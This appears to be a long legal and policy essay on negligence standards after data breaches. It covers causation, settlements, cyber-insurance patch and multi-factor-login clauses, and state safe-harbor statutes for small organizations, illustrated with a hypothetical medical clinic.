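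Judges are wary of statistics alone, and good logs would make them unnecessary by showing how the attacker got in. But because the patient carries the burden of proof, a careless clinic has a reason to keep poor logs. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son had drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. The lack of a lifeguard had also deprived the family of a witness, so the court made the motel prove that its failure to provide one did not cause the deaths. A patient could make the same argument against a clinic that should have kept a year of logs but kept only an hour's.

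The defense is much weaker against precautions that limit the damage after a break-in. Suppose the intruder copied the 30,000 records at a steady pace over five hours, and reasonable monitoring would have cut the connection after one hour. That would have saved about 24,000 records. If nobody knows the order in which the records were copied, each patient can say there was an 80 percent chance that monitoring would have saved their record. All 30,000 patients might then recover, although 6,000 of them would have lost their records anyway. If monitoring would have taken four hours to react, it would have saved only 6,000 records, each patient's chance would be 20 percent, and possibly none would recover. A log of the order of copying would avoid both results by showing which patients' records monitoring would have saved.

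Causation is easier to prove when the claim is that the clinic kept too much data online. If reasonable care required the clinic to move its 18,000 records of former patients to a disconnected disk, those patients can show that this would have protected their records, whatever flaw the thieves used. The 12,000 current patients can't use this argument, because the clinic needed their records online. After a zero-day attack, a patient's lawyer should start with measures of this kind and put patching last.

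A clinic may also argue that an AI agent would have kept trying until it found another way in. This is plausible in general but hard to prove in a particular case. The clinic would need evidence that the same attacker, in the same attack, had a second route that reasonable care would have left open. An attacker's control panel, like those in the Cairn case, could contain such evidence, but it could also show that the agent had failed everywhere else and was about to stop. Without a record, a court should be slow to excuse the clinic's failure on the ground that another route would have worked.

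### What settlements leave undecided

Law360's list for August 2024 to April 2026 contains six MOVEit settlements, totaling $31.4 million, and no trial. Arietis Health, a medical billing company, agreed to pay $2.8 million, the National Student Clearinghouse $9.95 million, Microsoft-owned Nuance $8.5 million, Cadence Bank $5.25 million, and a family-owned Nebraska bank $2.4 million. Bank of America and the accounting firm EY jointly agreed to pay $2.5 million.

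Older research suggests that settlement has long been common. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied more than 230 federal breach suits from 2000 to 2010. They found that about half of the suits that had ended were settled, and that defendants settled more often when plaintiffs alleged financial loss. Their figures predate *TransUnion* by more than ten years, so they are a poor guide to how many suits judges dismiss today.

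Two other companies agreed to settlements after breaches that each affected tens of millions of people. A federal judge approved Comcast's $117.5 million settlement in August (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Approves $117.5 Million Settlement in 'Complex' Comcast Data Breach Case*). Conduent, which processes records for other organizations, has agreed to a proposed $80 million settlement with 62 million class members (Law360, *Conduent Inks $80M Breach Deal With 62M Class Members*).

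| Defendant | Settlement | People affected | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduent | $80 million (proposed) | About 62 million | $1.29 |
| Comcast | $117.5 million | Almost 36 million | About $3.30 |
| Nuance | $8.5 million | More than 1 million | Under $8.50 |
| Bank of America and EY | $2.5 million | Nearly 200,000 | About $12.50 |

The amounts per person show roughly what a breach costs a defendant, not what anyone received, because lawyers' fees and administration come out of these sums and many people never file a claim. At these rates, the clinic would pay between $39,000 and $375,000 for its 30,000 patients. Even the higher figure is only about a tenth of the $3.5 million its patients lost in the earlier example.

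That is too little to change the clinic's decision about patching. Faster patching lowered its chance of a breach by seven percentage points and saved it $105,000 a year on its own losses. The lower chance of paying a $375,000 settlement adds about $26,000, for a total of $131,000, but faster patching costs $150,000. The clinic would also save on legal fees. If defending the suit cost $300,000, the total saving would reach $152,000, just enough to justify faster patching. Small breaches may well settle for more per person than large ones, so the incentive could be stronger. But lawsuits are a weak way to make a clinic account for its patients' losses if the main deterrent is the legal bills.

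Settlements also provide very little guidance on how much care the law requires. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts certified the class in the Cadence deal for settlement purposes only (*Order of Preliminary Approval*), so the bank's other opponents can't treat the certification as a ruling against it. A judge reviewing such a deal must decide whether it is fair to the people it covers, and may consider how strong their case is, but doesn't rule on whether the defendant was careless.

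Judges take this review of settlements seriously. A California judge withheld approval of a $2.3 million settlement over a cyberattack on a credit union because the filing was too generic to show whether members were getting a good bargain, according to Law360's *OE Fed Credit Union's $2.3M 'Boilerplate' Breach Deal Denied*. A New York judge wanted more detail on how a real estate finance company would notify people of its settlement and administer it, according to Law360's *SitusAMC's $5.3M Data Breach Deal Draws Judicial Scrutiny*. Better answers in either case would not have given other defenders any guidance on patching or alarms.

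On October 10, 2023, the software maker Citrix published a patch for a flaw in equipment that Comcast used. Intruders were in Comcast's systems from October 16 to 19. They got in six days after the patch came out, which was within Britain's 14-day limit for patching but past CISA's three-day limit. A verdict in the case against Comcast would have been evidence of how fast a large company has to patch. Comcast settled for $117.5 million instead, and the settlement doesn't show whether six days was too slow.

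Both sides had good reasons to settle. Plaintiffs in such cases risk losing on standing, causation or whether they can sue as a class, and may get nothing after years of work. A defendant risks damages multiplied across millions of people, and a trial would make its security failures public. But settlement hurts other organizations and their patients or customers, who have to infer the standard of care from courts' refusals to dismiss claims.

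No US court appears to have decided whether an organization was negligent for being unprepared for an AI-assisted attack, or for failing to use AI to defend itself. Suits against AI developers raise separate questions of duty and cause. The lack of rulings is unsurprising because the main wave of attacks began in the autumn of 2026 and breach litigation is slow. In the MOVEit case, the ruling on negligence came 26 months after the thefts. At that pace, a suit over an October 2026 breach would reach the same stage in December 2028. The first ruling may well establish only that the plaintiffs have alleged a foreseeable attack and a precaution that could have stopped it. The case could then settle before anyone decides how many days the defender had to act.

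## Using insurance to set and test the standard

Breach suits usually settle before a court decides how much security was enough, but an insurer has to judge that every time it sells or renews a cyber policy. If it can't tell careful clinics from careless ones, it loses money. Although its judgment binds only itself and its customer, a court can still learn from it which precautions are ordinary and, if the claims data is good enough, which of them work.

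### Application, policy and claim

An insurer judges the clinic's care at three points. When the clinic applies, it answers a questionnaire about its log-ins, patches and backups. Insurers now add automated scans and security ratings from outside firms, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. The insurer can then refuse the clinic, charge it more or offer it better terms. Some British insurers, for example, give discounts to firms with recognized defenses, such as those certified under Cyber Essentials.

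The policy also sets conditions that the clinic must meet all year, such as a deadline for installing patches. After a breach, the insurer compares the clinic's actual security with its answers and with those conditions. This check is the most thorough because the insurer's investigators now have the clinic's logs and a reason to look for a broken promise. An insurer that pays the claim may later try to recover the money from someone else, such as the software maker.

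Most cyber policies pay for the clinic's own losses, such as investigators' fees and lost income, and for claims by other people, including patients' lawsuits. Liability insurance exists largely to pay for harm caused by carelessness, so a clinic can be negligent toward its patients and still collect, provided it did what the policy required. But a clinic that took reasonable care overall can lose its cover for breaking one of the policy's conditions.

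### Five clauses and a $1 million claim

Suppose criminals break into the clinic through a flaw that has a patch, encrypt the clinic's files and demand a ransom. One of the clinic's remote accounts lacked multi-factor login. The clinic claims $1 million. The table applies one clause at a time and ignores the deductible. The amounts and percentages are invented, but the 30-day and 45-day limits come from real policies.

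| Clause | Terms in this example | Paid if the patch is 21 days old | Paid if the patch is 100 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to patch | Nothing after 30 days | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Known vulnerability | At most $250,000 if the flaw was in the public register | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Minimum security | Nothing if any remote account lacked multi-factor login | $0 | $0 |
| Ransomware coinsurance | The clinic bears 30% of a ransomware loss | $700,000 | $700,000 |
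| Sliding scale | Full payment for 45 days, then 50%, then 25% from day 90 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |

Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) gives an example of a strict failure-to-patch clause, under which the insurer denies the claim if the policyholder left a flaw with a severity score of 8 out of 10 unpatched for 30 days. Airmic's *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026), a briefing by the broker WTW, describes vaguer clauses that limit or deny cover when an organization didn't install patches "in a reasonable timeframe". Like negligence law, that wording doesn't give the clinic a deadline in days.

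A known-vulnerability clause can apply even when the patch is new, because it depends on whether the flaw was known. Many wordings are less strict than the one in the table. *A ticking time bomb* (2023), by the Australian law firm Allens, reports that the limits commonly apply when a flaw was public and had a fix, and the policyholder took "no action" for 30 days. A clinic that switched off remote access while it waited to patch would have a good argument under that wording, because it took action, but a poor one under a clause that mentions only patches. The limits also commonly apply to software that its maker no longer supports.

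Minimum-security clauses are clearest when they name the controls they require. WTW describes a broader kind that requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity practices" and lets the insurer limit or deny cover if the policyholder falls short. If an insurer enforced such a clause literally, it would refuse to pay for much of the negligence that a clinic bought insurance against. A clinic should ask the insurer to replace the broad wording with a list of controls.

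Ransomware coinsurance gives clinics a reason to avoid an attack, but it doesn't test care, because a careful clinic and a careless one pay the same 30 percent. The thieves in the clinic's original breach demanded no ransom, so whether the clause applied would depend on how the policy defined ransomware. If the $250,000 limit and the 30 percent share both apply, the insurer pays $250,000 or $175,000, depending on which it applies first.

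The best-documented sliding scale is the insurer Chubb's Neglected Software Exploit Endorsement. It gives policyholders 45 days to install an update, because even well-run organizations sometimes have to test updates first (Chubb 2021). After that, the policyholder bears a share of the loss that increases at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days. Allens mentions scales that reduce the payment to as little as 5 or 10 percent of the maximum.

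A sliding scale gives better incentives than a single cutoff. Under a 30-day exclusion, a clinic that has missed the deadline gains no insurance by patching on day 40 unless the policy restores cover from then on. Missing the deadline by one day through an honest mistake can cost the clinic $1 million, and patients also lose if it can't pay them without its insurer.

Tiago Henriques, the chief underwriting officer of the insurer Coalition, objects to both kinds of deadline when they treat every serious flaw alike. He told Canadian Underwriter that hackers exploit only about 1 to 2 percent of newly published flaws. A severity score measures how much damage a flaw could do, so a clinic working to a 30-day limit may hurry to fix a flaw that nobody exploits. CISA's table avoids much of this problem by also including exposure and known attacks. Coalition competes with the insurers it criticizes,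 but the objection is sound.

Sources disagree about how common these clauses are. Allens wrote in 2023 that many market-standard policies had them. Coalition's *Taking responsibility in the age of non-stop CVEs* says that patch-deadline exclusions "aren't widely deployed", that brokers have resisted them, and that recent examples came mostly from outside the United States. Both may be right, since Allens' description also includes partial limits and unsupported software. An expert should read the policy in the case before relying on either source.

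Patch clauses are also lenient by the standards of 2026. The clinic's 21-day delay broke Britain's 14-day limit but would not reduce its insurance payment under Chubb's 45-day grace period. If attackers strike within a week of a patch's release, such a clause will rarely reduce a payment, though it matters more for attacks on old flaws.

### Three disputes over promised security

The first well-known test of such a promise was *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health*. In late 2013, the records of about 32,500 patients of Cottage, a California hospital group, were open to anyone on the internet. Cottage's insurer, Columbia, paid a $4.125 million settlement but reserved the right to ask for the money back, and sued in 2015. Cottage had said on its insurance application that it checked for patches at least weekly and installed them within 30 days. The policy excluded losses from any failure to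 "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" described in the application.

The word "continuously" makes that a very strict promise. Almost every organization misses a patch sometimes, so a court that enforced the exclusion literally could leave an ordinary policyholder with little cover. A federal judge dismissed the suit without deciding this, because the policy required the parties to try mediation first.

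Travelers went further against International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS had said that it required multi-factor login for remote access and administrators' accounts. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers alleged that ICS had used it only for its firewall, not for its servers. Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. ICS agreed within two months, so the court never had to decide whether the missing control had let the attackers in.

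Rescission is the harshest of these remedies because it cancels cover for every claim, including those unrelated to the false answer. The insurer generally has to show that the answer was material, meaning that the truth would have changed whether it sold the policy or what it charged. It doesn't always have to show that the missing control caused the loss.

The cause did matter in the third dispute. In February 2024, ransomware disabled about 80 percent of the network of the city of Hamilton, Ontario. The city refused to pay a ransom of about C$18.5 million and had spent C$18.3 million dealing with the attack by mid-2025. Its insurer refused the claim because the policy excluded losses whose root cause was a lack of multi-factor login, which the city had not finished introducing. Clauses like this are closer to negligence law, because a policyholder wouldn't lose its cover over a missing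 safeguard that made no difference.

The clinic could easily make ICS's mistake. Suppose the form asks whether the clinic requires multi-factor login for all remote access. Its sixty employees have tokens, but the company that maintains the server uses an old account with only a password, so answering "yes" would be false. The safe answer is to name the exception and give a date for fixing it, even if the insurer then charges more. Careful answers may matter more now. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Exclusions to Expect in 2026* cites an Allianz report that insurers are applying long-standing exclusions more rigorously.

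The three disputes are better evidence of custom than of how much security is reasonable, because none produced a ruling on that question. By 2022, a large insurer considered multi-factor login important enough to cancel a manufacturer's policy over it, which makes it hard for a similar company to argue that the control is unusual.

### Which precautions go with fewer claims

Insurers and brokers can compare how many organizations with and without a particular security control had a breach. The broker Marsh McLennan did this in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which matched its North American clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Coalition's 2024 claims report and At-Bay's 2025 *InsurSec* research relied more on what the two insurers could see from outside their policyholders' networks.

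| Source and sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan, clients who completed its questionnaire | Hardened systems (unneeded functions and accounts removed) or not | 5.6 times less likely to have an incident |
| Marsh McLennan, same sample | High-severity flaws patched within 7 days or not | 2.2 times less likely |
| Marsh McLennan, same sample | Multi-factor login on all remote and administrator access and sensitive data, or not | 1.4 times less likely |
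| Coalition, policyholders in 2023 | Remote desktop open to the internet or not | 2.5 times as likely to make a claim |
| At-Bay, more than 100,000 policy-years | Cisco or Citrix remote-access gateways on the premises, or no gateway detected | 6.8 times as likely to suffer an attack |

Taken at face value, Marsh McLennan's patching figure would lower the clinic's yearly chance of a breach from 10 percent to about 4.6 percent. With a $5 million loss, that would save about $270,000 a year, well above the $150,000 cost of faster patching. Patching breaks even at a reduction of three percentage points, so it would be worth its cost even if only 56 percent of the apparent reduction were real. Multi-factor login has the smallest effect in the table, but it would still save about $143,000 a year, and the clinic's tokens cost $3,000. A court deciding what to require should therefore consider a measure's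 price as well as the size of its effect.

These calculations assume that the precaution caused the difference, which the data can't establish. An organization that removes every unneeded account probably also has good staff, tested backups and an attentive board. In the gateway comparison, organizations with no detectable gateway may be smaller and keep everything in the cloud. At-Bay's figure is weak evidence that the clinic should avoid a gateway, because the clinic's alternative was an open log-in page.

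Bias can also run the other way. In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a peer-reviewed review of the research, Woods and Böhme showed how simple comparisons can link more security spending to more break-ins, because attractive targets spend more and face more attacks. In studies that accounted for exposure and threat, security helped explain who suffered break-ins.

The samples are also selected, because insurers have already turned away some of the worst applicants. Their customers' questionnaires may be as inaccurate as ICS's. Outsiders can seldom check the analysis because insurers own the underlying claims data, and some of these insurers also sell security services. All five comparisons predate the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, which may have changed how well each measure works.

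An experiment would be better evidence than another correlation, and a court could give it far more weight. An insurer could offer free tokens to a random half of its small customers who lacked them, then compare the two groups' claims. If 1 percent of customers normally make a claim each year and the tokens halved that rate, about 4,700 customers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference in one year. Large insurers have that many customers.

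The newest claims totals can't show which precautions work. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, covers the annual report of US state insurance regulators. It cites Chubb figures in which claims by large companies fell from 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to 10 in 2025, while their average cost doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The cost per policy therefore rose from about $330,000 to $440,000. Currat and colleagues credit better security for limiting the number of claims. That is plausible, but higher deductibles could also have kept small claims from reaching insurers.

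### Prices before and after October

Insurers had been cutting prices while their losses rose. According to the regulators' report, US insurers' loss ratio rose to 53 percent in 2025 from 48.7 percent, meaning that claims took up 53 cents of each premium dollar. That leaves room for expenses and profit, but it was the highest ratio since the ransomware surge of the pandemic. Claims rose 20 percent, but the number of policies rose 33 percent, so claims per policy fell, partly because most new policies were small additions to other insurance.

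Insurers raised prices at once during the earlier surge, but they didn't this time. Christopher Graham of the rating agency AM Best, quoted in Reinsurance News, said that the loss ratio was rising while price cuts were "even accelerating". In September 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reported a similar warning from Moody's, and *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) suggested that prices might be near their floor because buyers were finding further cuts harder to get. By mid-October, prices had fallen about 5 percent for the year, after a 13 percent drop in 2025, according to *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

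Incidents reported by Marsh's clients then rose from 48 in the last two weeks of May to 105 in the last two weeks of October. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Meredith Schnur of Marsh, who attributed "a significant number of these" to AI. She also blamed the speed at which companies were adopting AI and the longer time they took to contain attacks. The two periods are a small sample, and the article doesn't give the number of clients in each.

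Cyber insurance prices have so far stopped falling but have not jumped. On December 8, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reported an S&P Global Ratings forecast that US prices might rise in the second half of 2027, while European insurers remained under pressure. Forecasts of total premiums have risen more. Swiss Re's projections, published before the worst of October's attacks, implied growth of about 4 percent in 2027, while GlobalData's later forecast was 10 percent. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the attacks, because the two forecasts come from different firms.

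The slow response matters for the standard of care. If the clinic renewed in September, its price won't reflect October's attacks until the following September. A low premium also reflects competition and plentiful capital, so a defendant that cites one doesn't by itself show that specialists saw little danger. Currat and colleagues stress that the price an insurer charges can differ substantially from its own estimate of the risk.

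### The clinic's own AI and the attacker's AI

Many insurers have introduced AI exclusions, but most concern harm from AI that the policyholder uses, such as the clinic's AI assistant sending one patient's test results to another patient. Criminals using an AI agent to steal the records is a different risk, and a policy can cover one and exclude the other.

The fullest survey of the first risk is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Romanosky and Robinson published at the research organization RAND on September 16, 2026. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes how they read insurers' filings with state regulators and sorted the market into three groups:

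- Some insurers exclude AI losses. Berkley filed an exclusion that reaches the use and development of AI, staff training and even statements about AI.
- Some cover particular AI losses. Munich Re, for example, insures against models that perform badly or invent facts.
- Most neither include nor exclude them, and RAND inferred the size of this group by elimination.

RAND concluded that when a policy is silent on a risk, cover is still possible but a dispute is more likely. Insurers had the same problem with hacking itself. According to Currat and colleagues, about 85 percent of the insured losses from NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017, fell under property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks.

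Many exclusions use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose wording appears in more than 80 percent of US property and casualty policies. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, reports that more than 60 insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions. A filing lets an insurer add the clause but doesn't prove that it has, and RAND had no data on how many policies contain these forms.

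Cover for AI-assisted attacks looks much safer. In April, the broker George Grimshaw said in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) that insurers might start to exclude these attacks. By June, WTW saw no clear evidence of such exclusions and wrote that cyber policies generally cover an attack whatever tools the attacker used. Currat and colleagues likewise found that most cyber policies had not excluded AI risks.

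An exclusion for AI-assisted attacks would work badly. A clinic seldom knows which tools the criminals used, and its insurer would have a reason to find signs of AI in every case. If most criminals come to use AI, the exclusion would remove most of the cover. It also wouldn't depend on how careful the clinic had been, since the clinic can't choose its attacker's software.

Loose wording can still make the two risks hard to separate. According to the law firm Fenwick, ISO's exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury "arising out of, or attributable to, generative AI". If criminals used an AI agent to disable the clinic's equipment and a patient was hurt, the general liability insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the attackers' AI. Cyber policies generally exclude bodily injury, so the clinic might have no cover under either policy. A court could well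 reject the insurer's argument, but the clinic should ask its broker to get the exclusion limited to AI that the clinic itself uses.

Stolen AI accounts are another borderline case. *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill* (Hinton, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool that runs on account keys stolen from customers of AI companies, so the key's owner pays for someone else's attack. Some insurers, including QBE, now set lower coverage limits for such losses. A clinic can reduce this risk by setting its own spending limit on the account.

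### Many claims from one flaw

Insurers worry more about many customers suffering losses at once than about any single breach. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 organizations that each pay $5,000 a year. In an ordinary year, 1 percent of them make claims, which average $250,000. The insurer collects $50 million and pays out $25 million. If attackers then use one flaw in a common program to break into 5 percent of the customers, the insurer owes another $125 million, or two and a half years of premiums.

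This becomes more likely as flaws become easier to find, particularly in software as common as MOVEit or PHP. Shared suppliers add to the danger. Three companies provide more than 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a major outage in 2025. RAND also lists failures in an AI model that many businesses depend on, and court rulings that suddenly make a common use of AI unlawful.

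Insurers respond by limiting cover for widespread events, narrowing cover for failures at suppliers, and buying reinsurance. Investors take on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds for cyber losses, which totaled more than $1.3 billion in 2025, according to the state regulators' report. Grimshaw raised the possibility that Lloyd's of London might require exclusions for AI attacks across its market, as it did for state-backed attacks.

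These limits apply however careful the customer was, though they can easily be mistaken for judgments about care. If a policy pays at most $250,000 for a widespread event, a clinic that patched within hours has the same cap as one that waited a month. A patient's lawyer therefore shouldn't cite the reduced payment as proof that the insurer found the clinic careless. A better limit would exempt customers who could prove that they had patched on time or closed off the exposed system, which would give customers a reason to take those steps.

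### Whether insurers have raised the standard

Insurers have raised the minimum standard for security. Currat and colleagues report that when ransomware losses surged during the pandemic, many insurers began to require multi-factor login, better detection on individual machines, and separated networks. They also cite research that found insured organizations had better security habits. An insurer's questionnaire can reach thousands of firms in a year, far faster than a statute or a line of court decisions.

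Competition has since kept insurers from taking the next step, especially on patching speed. Insurers cut prices for years while attackers got faster, and an insurer that shortened its grace period alone could lose customers to one that didn't. HeroDevs' *Cyber insurance and end of life software* argues that, at least for unsupported software, insurers now tighten the policy wording instead of raising premiums. HeroDevs sells support for old software, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument fits the spread of clauses that affect a customer only when it makes a claim. Such a clause can't make the clinic patch faster if the clinic first notices it after a breach.

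The price of insurance also gives the clinic little reason to do more. In the earlier example, faster patching saved the clinic $105,000 a year on its own losses. If insurance pays $1 million of those losses, the clinic's own saving drops to $35,000, and the insurer saves the other $70,000. Unless the insurer passes that saving on as a lower premium, insurance makes the clinic less willing to patch quickly.

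Many policies are also too cheap to pay for much checking. In the state regulators' figures, cyber cover added to other policies made up 62.8 percent of cyber policies but 3.9 percent of premiums. If both shares refer to the $7.46 billion in premiums that domestic insurers wrote, the average addition cost about $80 a year, which might pay for an automated scan but not for anyone to discuss the results. Only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of small and midsize businesses have any cyber insurance.

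A court should therefore weigh an insurer's requirements differently depending on what they cover. If most insurers require clinics to use multi-factor login, that is good evidence that the control is customary and affordable, and a clinic without it should have to explain why. A grace period is much weaker evidence in a clinic's favor. It sets when the insurer starts to pay less, and the insurer chose it partly to keep customers, without counting most of the harm a delay could do to patients.

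## Adjusting the standard for small organizations

Many small organizations have nobody who can keep up with a three-day patching schedule. A second invented clinic has 40 employees, 20,000 patient records and no IT staff. A breach would cost the clinic $1 million and its patients $2 million. Criminals can now afford to attack targets this small. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas enacts liability shield from punitive damages for certain small businesses* (2025) notes that plaintiffs' lawyers have sued small and midsize businesses even over breaches that affected relatively few people.

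### One standard for everyone, or a scaled one

Negligence law usually ignores a defendant's personal limits. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case, a man built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment. The court held him to the care of an ordinary prudent person, because a standard based on each individual's judgment would vary as much as the length of people's feet.

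The same argument applies to hacking. A stolen diagnosis hurts a patient just as much whether it came from a small clinic or a hospital chain. Patients also can't compare the two organizations' security before choosing. A lower standard for small clinics would favor the organizations least able to protect data. A clinic that can't afford to protect 20,000 records online can keep fewer of them online.

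Those who favor a scaled standard answer that a small clinic would have to spend far more per patient to match a hospital chain's security, and might close instead. A standard that small clinics can't meet also gives them no guidance, since they would be judged careless whatever they did. US health-data law already lets organizations consider their own capabilities when choosing security measures.

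Comparing a precaution's cost with the loss it prevents settles part of this dispute. Suppose an alarm service costs $30,000 a year and lowers the chance of a breach by two percentage points. For the 40-person clinic, with $3 million at stake, the service is worth $60,000, so a court should require it. For a doctor working alone with 2,000 records and $300,000 at stake, it is worth only $6,000. The standard is lower for the doctor because less harm is at stake, regardless of the doctor's wealth.

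The number of employees is therefore a poor basis for scaling the standard, since a billing company with fifteen employees could hold five million medical records. But even a standard based on the data an organization holds leaves the lone doctor's patients less protected than a hospital's, because the alarm costs about the same however many records it protects. The law can't remove that difference by demanding more of the doctor, so somebody has to make the alarm cheaper.

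### How a safe harbor works

Several states have tried to make the standard more predictable with safe harbor statutes, which give a defense or a limit on liability to organizations that follow a named security framework. Ohio's took effect in November 2018, and Texas's law for small businesses, SB 2610, took effect in September 2025. The table summarizes the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* and the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025).

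| | Ohio | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Businesses of any size that handle personal information | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees that hold sensitive personal information |
| Security program | Written, and reasonably conforms to a named framework | Conforms to a named framework, with requirements that rise at 20 and 100 employees |
| What the business must prove | That it created, maintained and complied with the program | That it had implemented and maintained the program at the time of the breach |
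| Protection | A defense to tort claims that blame poor security for the breach | No exemplary damages |
| Time to adopt a revised framework | One year | One year, or until the revision's own start date if that is later |

In Ohio, the 40-person clinic would first choose a security framework. It could use a general one, such as NIST's or the controls published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), or the HIPAA Security Rule, which it must already follow. It would then write a security program that suits its size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. It would also have to follow that program in practice.

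The statute provides an affirmative defense, so after a breach the clinic has to prove all this. That may be hard, because many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, as Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out. The clinic would need dated records and probably an expert. If it succeeds, it defeats the patients' negligence claim, but it could still face claims for breach of contract and penalties from federal regulators.

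In Texas, a business with 20 to 99 employees can't be made to pay exemplary damages if it meets "moderate requirements", including the most basic group of CIS controls. A clinic must also conform to HIPAA. Exemplary damages punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, and Texas generally allows them only for fraud, malice or gross negligence. A clinic that ran a serious security program would rarely have owed them anyway, so the reward is small. The statute leaves the ordinary duty of care unchanged, and the patients can still claim their full $2 million.

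Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls the Texas version the weakest of these laws. It also warns that plaintiffs may read "conform" as requiring 100 percent compliance, and that the statute doesn't specify the "simplified" and "moderate" requirements. Another weakness is that the tiers depend on headcount. The fifteen-person billing company with five million records falls into the lowest tier. That tier mentions only password policies and staff training, although the statute separately requires every program to conform to a framework. Ohio's list of factors suits that company better because it includes the sensitivity of the data.

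Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) surveys the other state laws as of April 2026. Utah and Iowa offer defenses like Ohio's, and Connecticut bars punitive damages. In suits under Oklahoma's breach-notification act, those who used "reasonable safeguards" and gave the required notice have had a defense since January 2026. This defense adds little certainty, since the clinic still has to show that its safeguards were reasonable. West Virginia's governor vetoed a safe harbor that the legislature passed in 2024, according to Troutman Pepper (2024).

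Tennessee and Nebraska protect organizations from class actions unless they were grossly negligent or worse, without requiring them to have a security program. This may protect a careless clinic more than the Texas law protects a careful one, because if 20,000 patients each lost $100, almost none would hire a lawyer to sue alone.

### Frameworks that change slowly

NIST published its framework in 2014 and revised it in 2018 and 2024. A safe harbor gives a business another year to comply with a revision. If a revision in January 2027 set a three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws, an Ohio business could keep following the old version until January 2028.

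The controls that security frameworks list, such as multi-factor login, limited permissions and tested backups, have held up well, and most of the weaknesses that Britain's NCSC saw attackers using in autumn 2026 were old ones. The frameworks' time limits have held up less well. The basic CIS controls call for automated updates at least monthly, but attackers were using the php2shell flaws within days, so a clinic could follow the controls and still update too late.

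Certification to a framework doesn't guarantee the basics either. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), done for Britain's technology department (DSIT), found that 42 percent of 53 organizations certified to ISO 27001 said they met only some of the controls in the much simpler Cyber Essentials scheme. The sample is small, but the result is relevant because ISO 27001 is on both states' lists.

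The statutes leave some room for new threats. Ohio requires a program designed to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards", so a patient could argue that a program written in 2023 and never revised no longer meets that requirement after the public warnings of 2026. Simon and colleagues similarly predict that courts and regulators will measure security against the current threat rather than a "static benchmark". But the safe harbor gives organizations less certainty if courts rely heavily on the "anticipated threats" language.

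A better statute could take its list of controls from a framework and its deadlines from a source that is updated as attacks change, such as CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. A small clinic has no one to check the catalog every day, so it would need a supplier to follow it on the clinic's behalf.

### Moving the work to someone who can do it

Automatic updates are the cheapest way for a clinic to keep its software patched. AI may help researchers find many more flaws, but a clinic will still have the same number of programs to update, and one update can fix a hundred flaws. After Microsoft fixed an unusually large number of flaws in July 2026, the SANS Institute, a security training organization, reminded readers that "You still own the same number of Microsoft products". A clinic that lets its office computers update themselves avoids most of the work of installing patches, at the risk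 of an occasional faulty update. Its log-in server or imaging machines may still need someone to install patches by hand.

A managed service is an outside company that patches and watches its customers' systems. Watching at all hours takes about five people. At $100,000 a year per person, including overheads, they would cost one clinic $500,000 a year, but only $5,000 per clinic if a hundred clinics shared them. If the shared service were as effective as the $30,000 alarm service, it would be worth requiring even of the doctor with 2,000 records.

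The service can also let attackers in, because it has access to all its customers' machines. In August 2026, CISA added a flaw in N-able's N-central, a program for managing computers remotely, to its catalog of exploited flaws. According to the SANS Institute, an earlier patch was incomplete, so attackers could still bypass the log-in and take over accounts. As with MOVEit, one flaw in a shared program can expose many organizations at once. A clinic should ask how a provider protects the provider's own accounts before asking how fast it patches.

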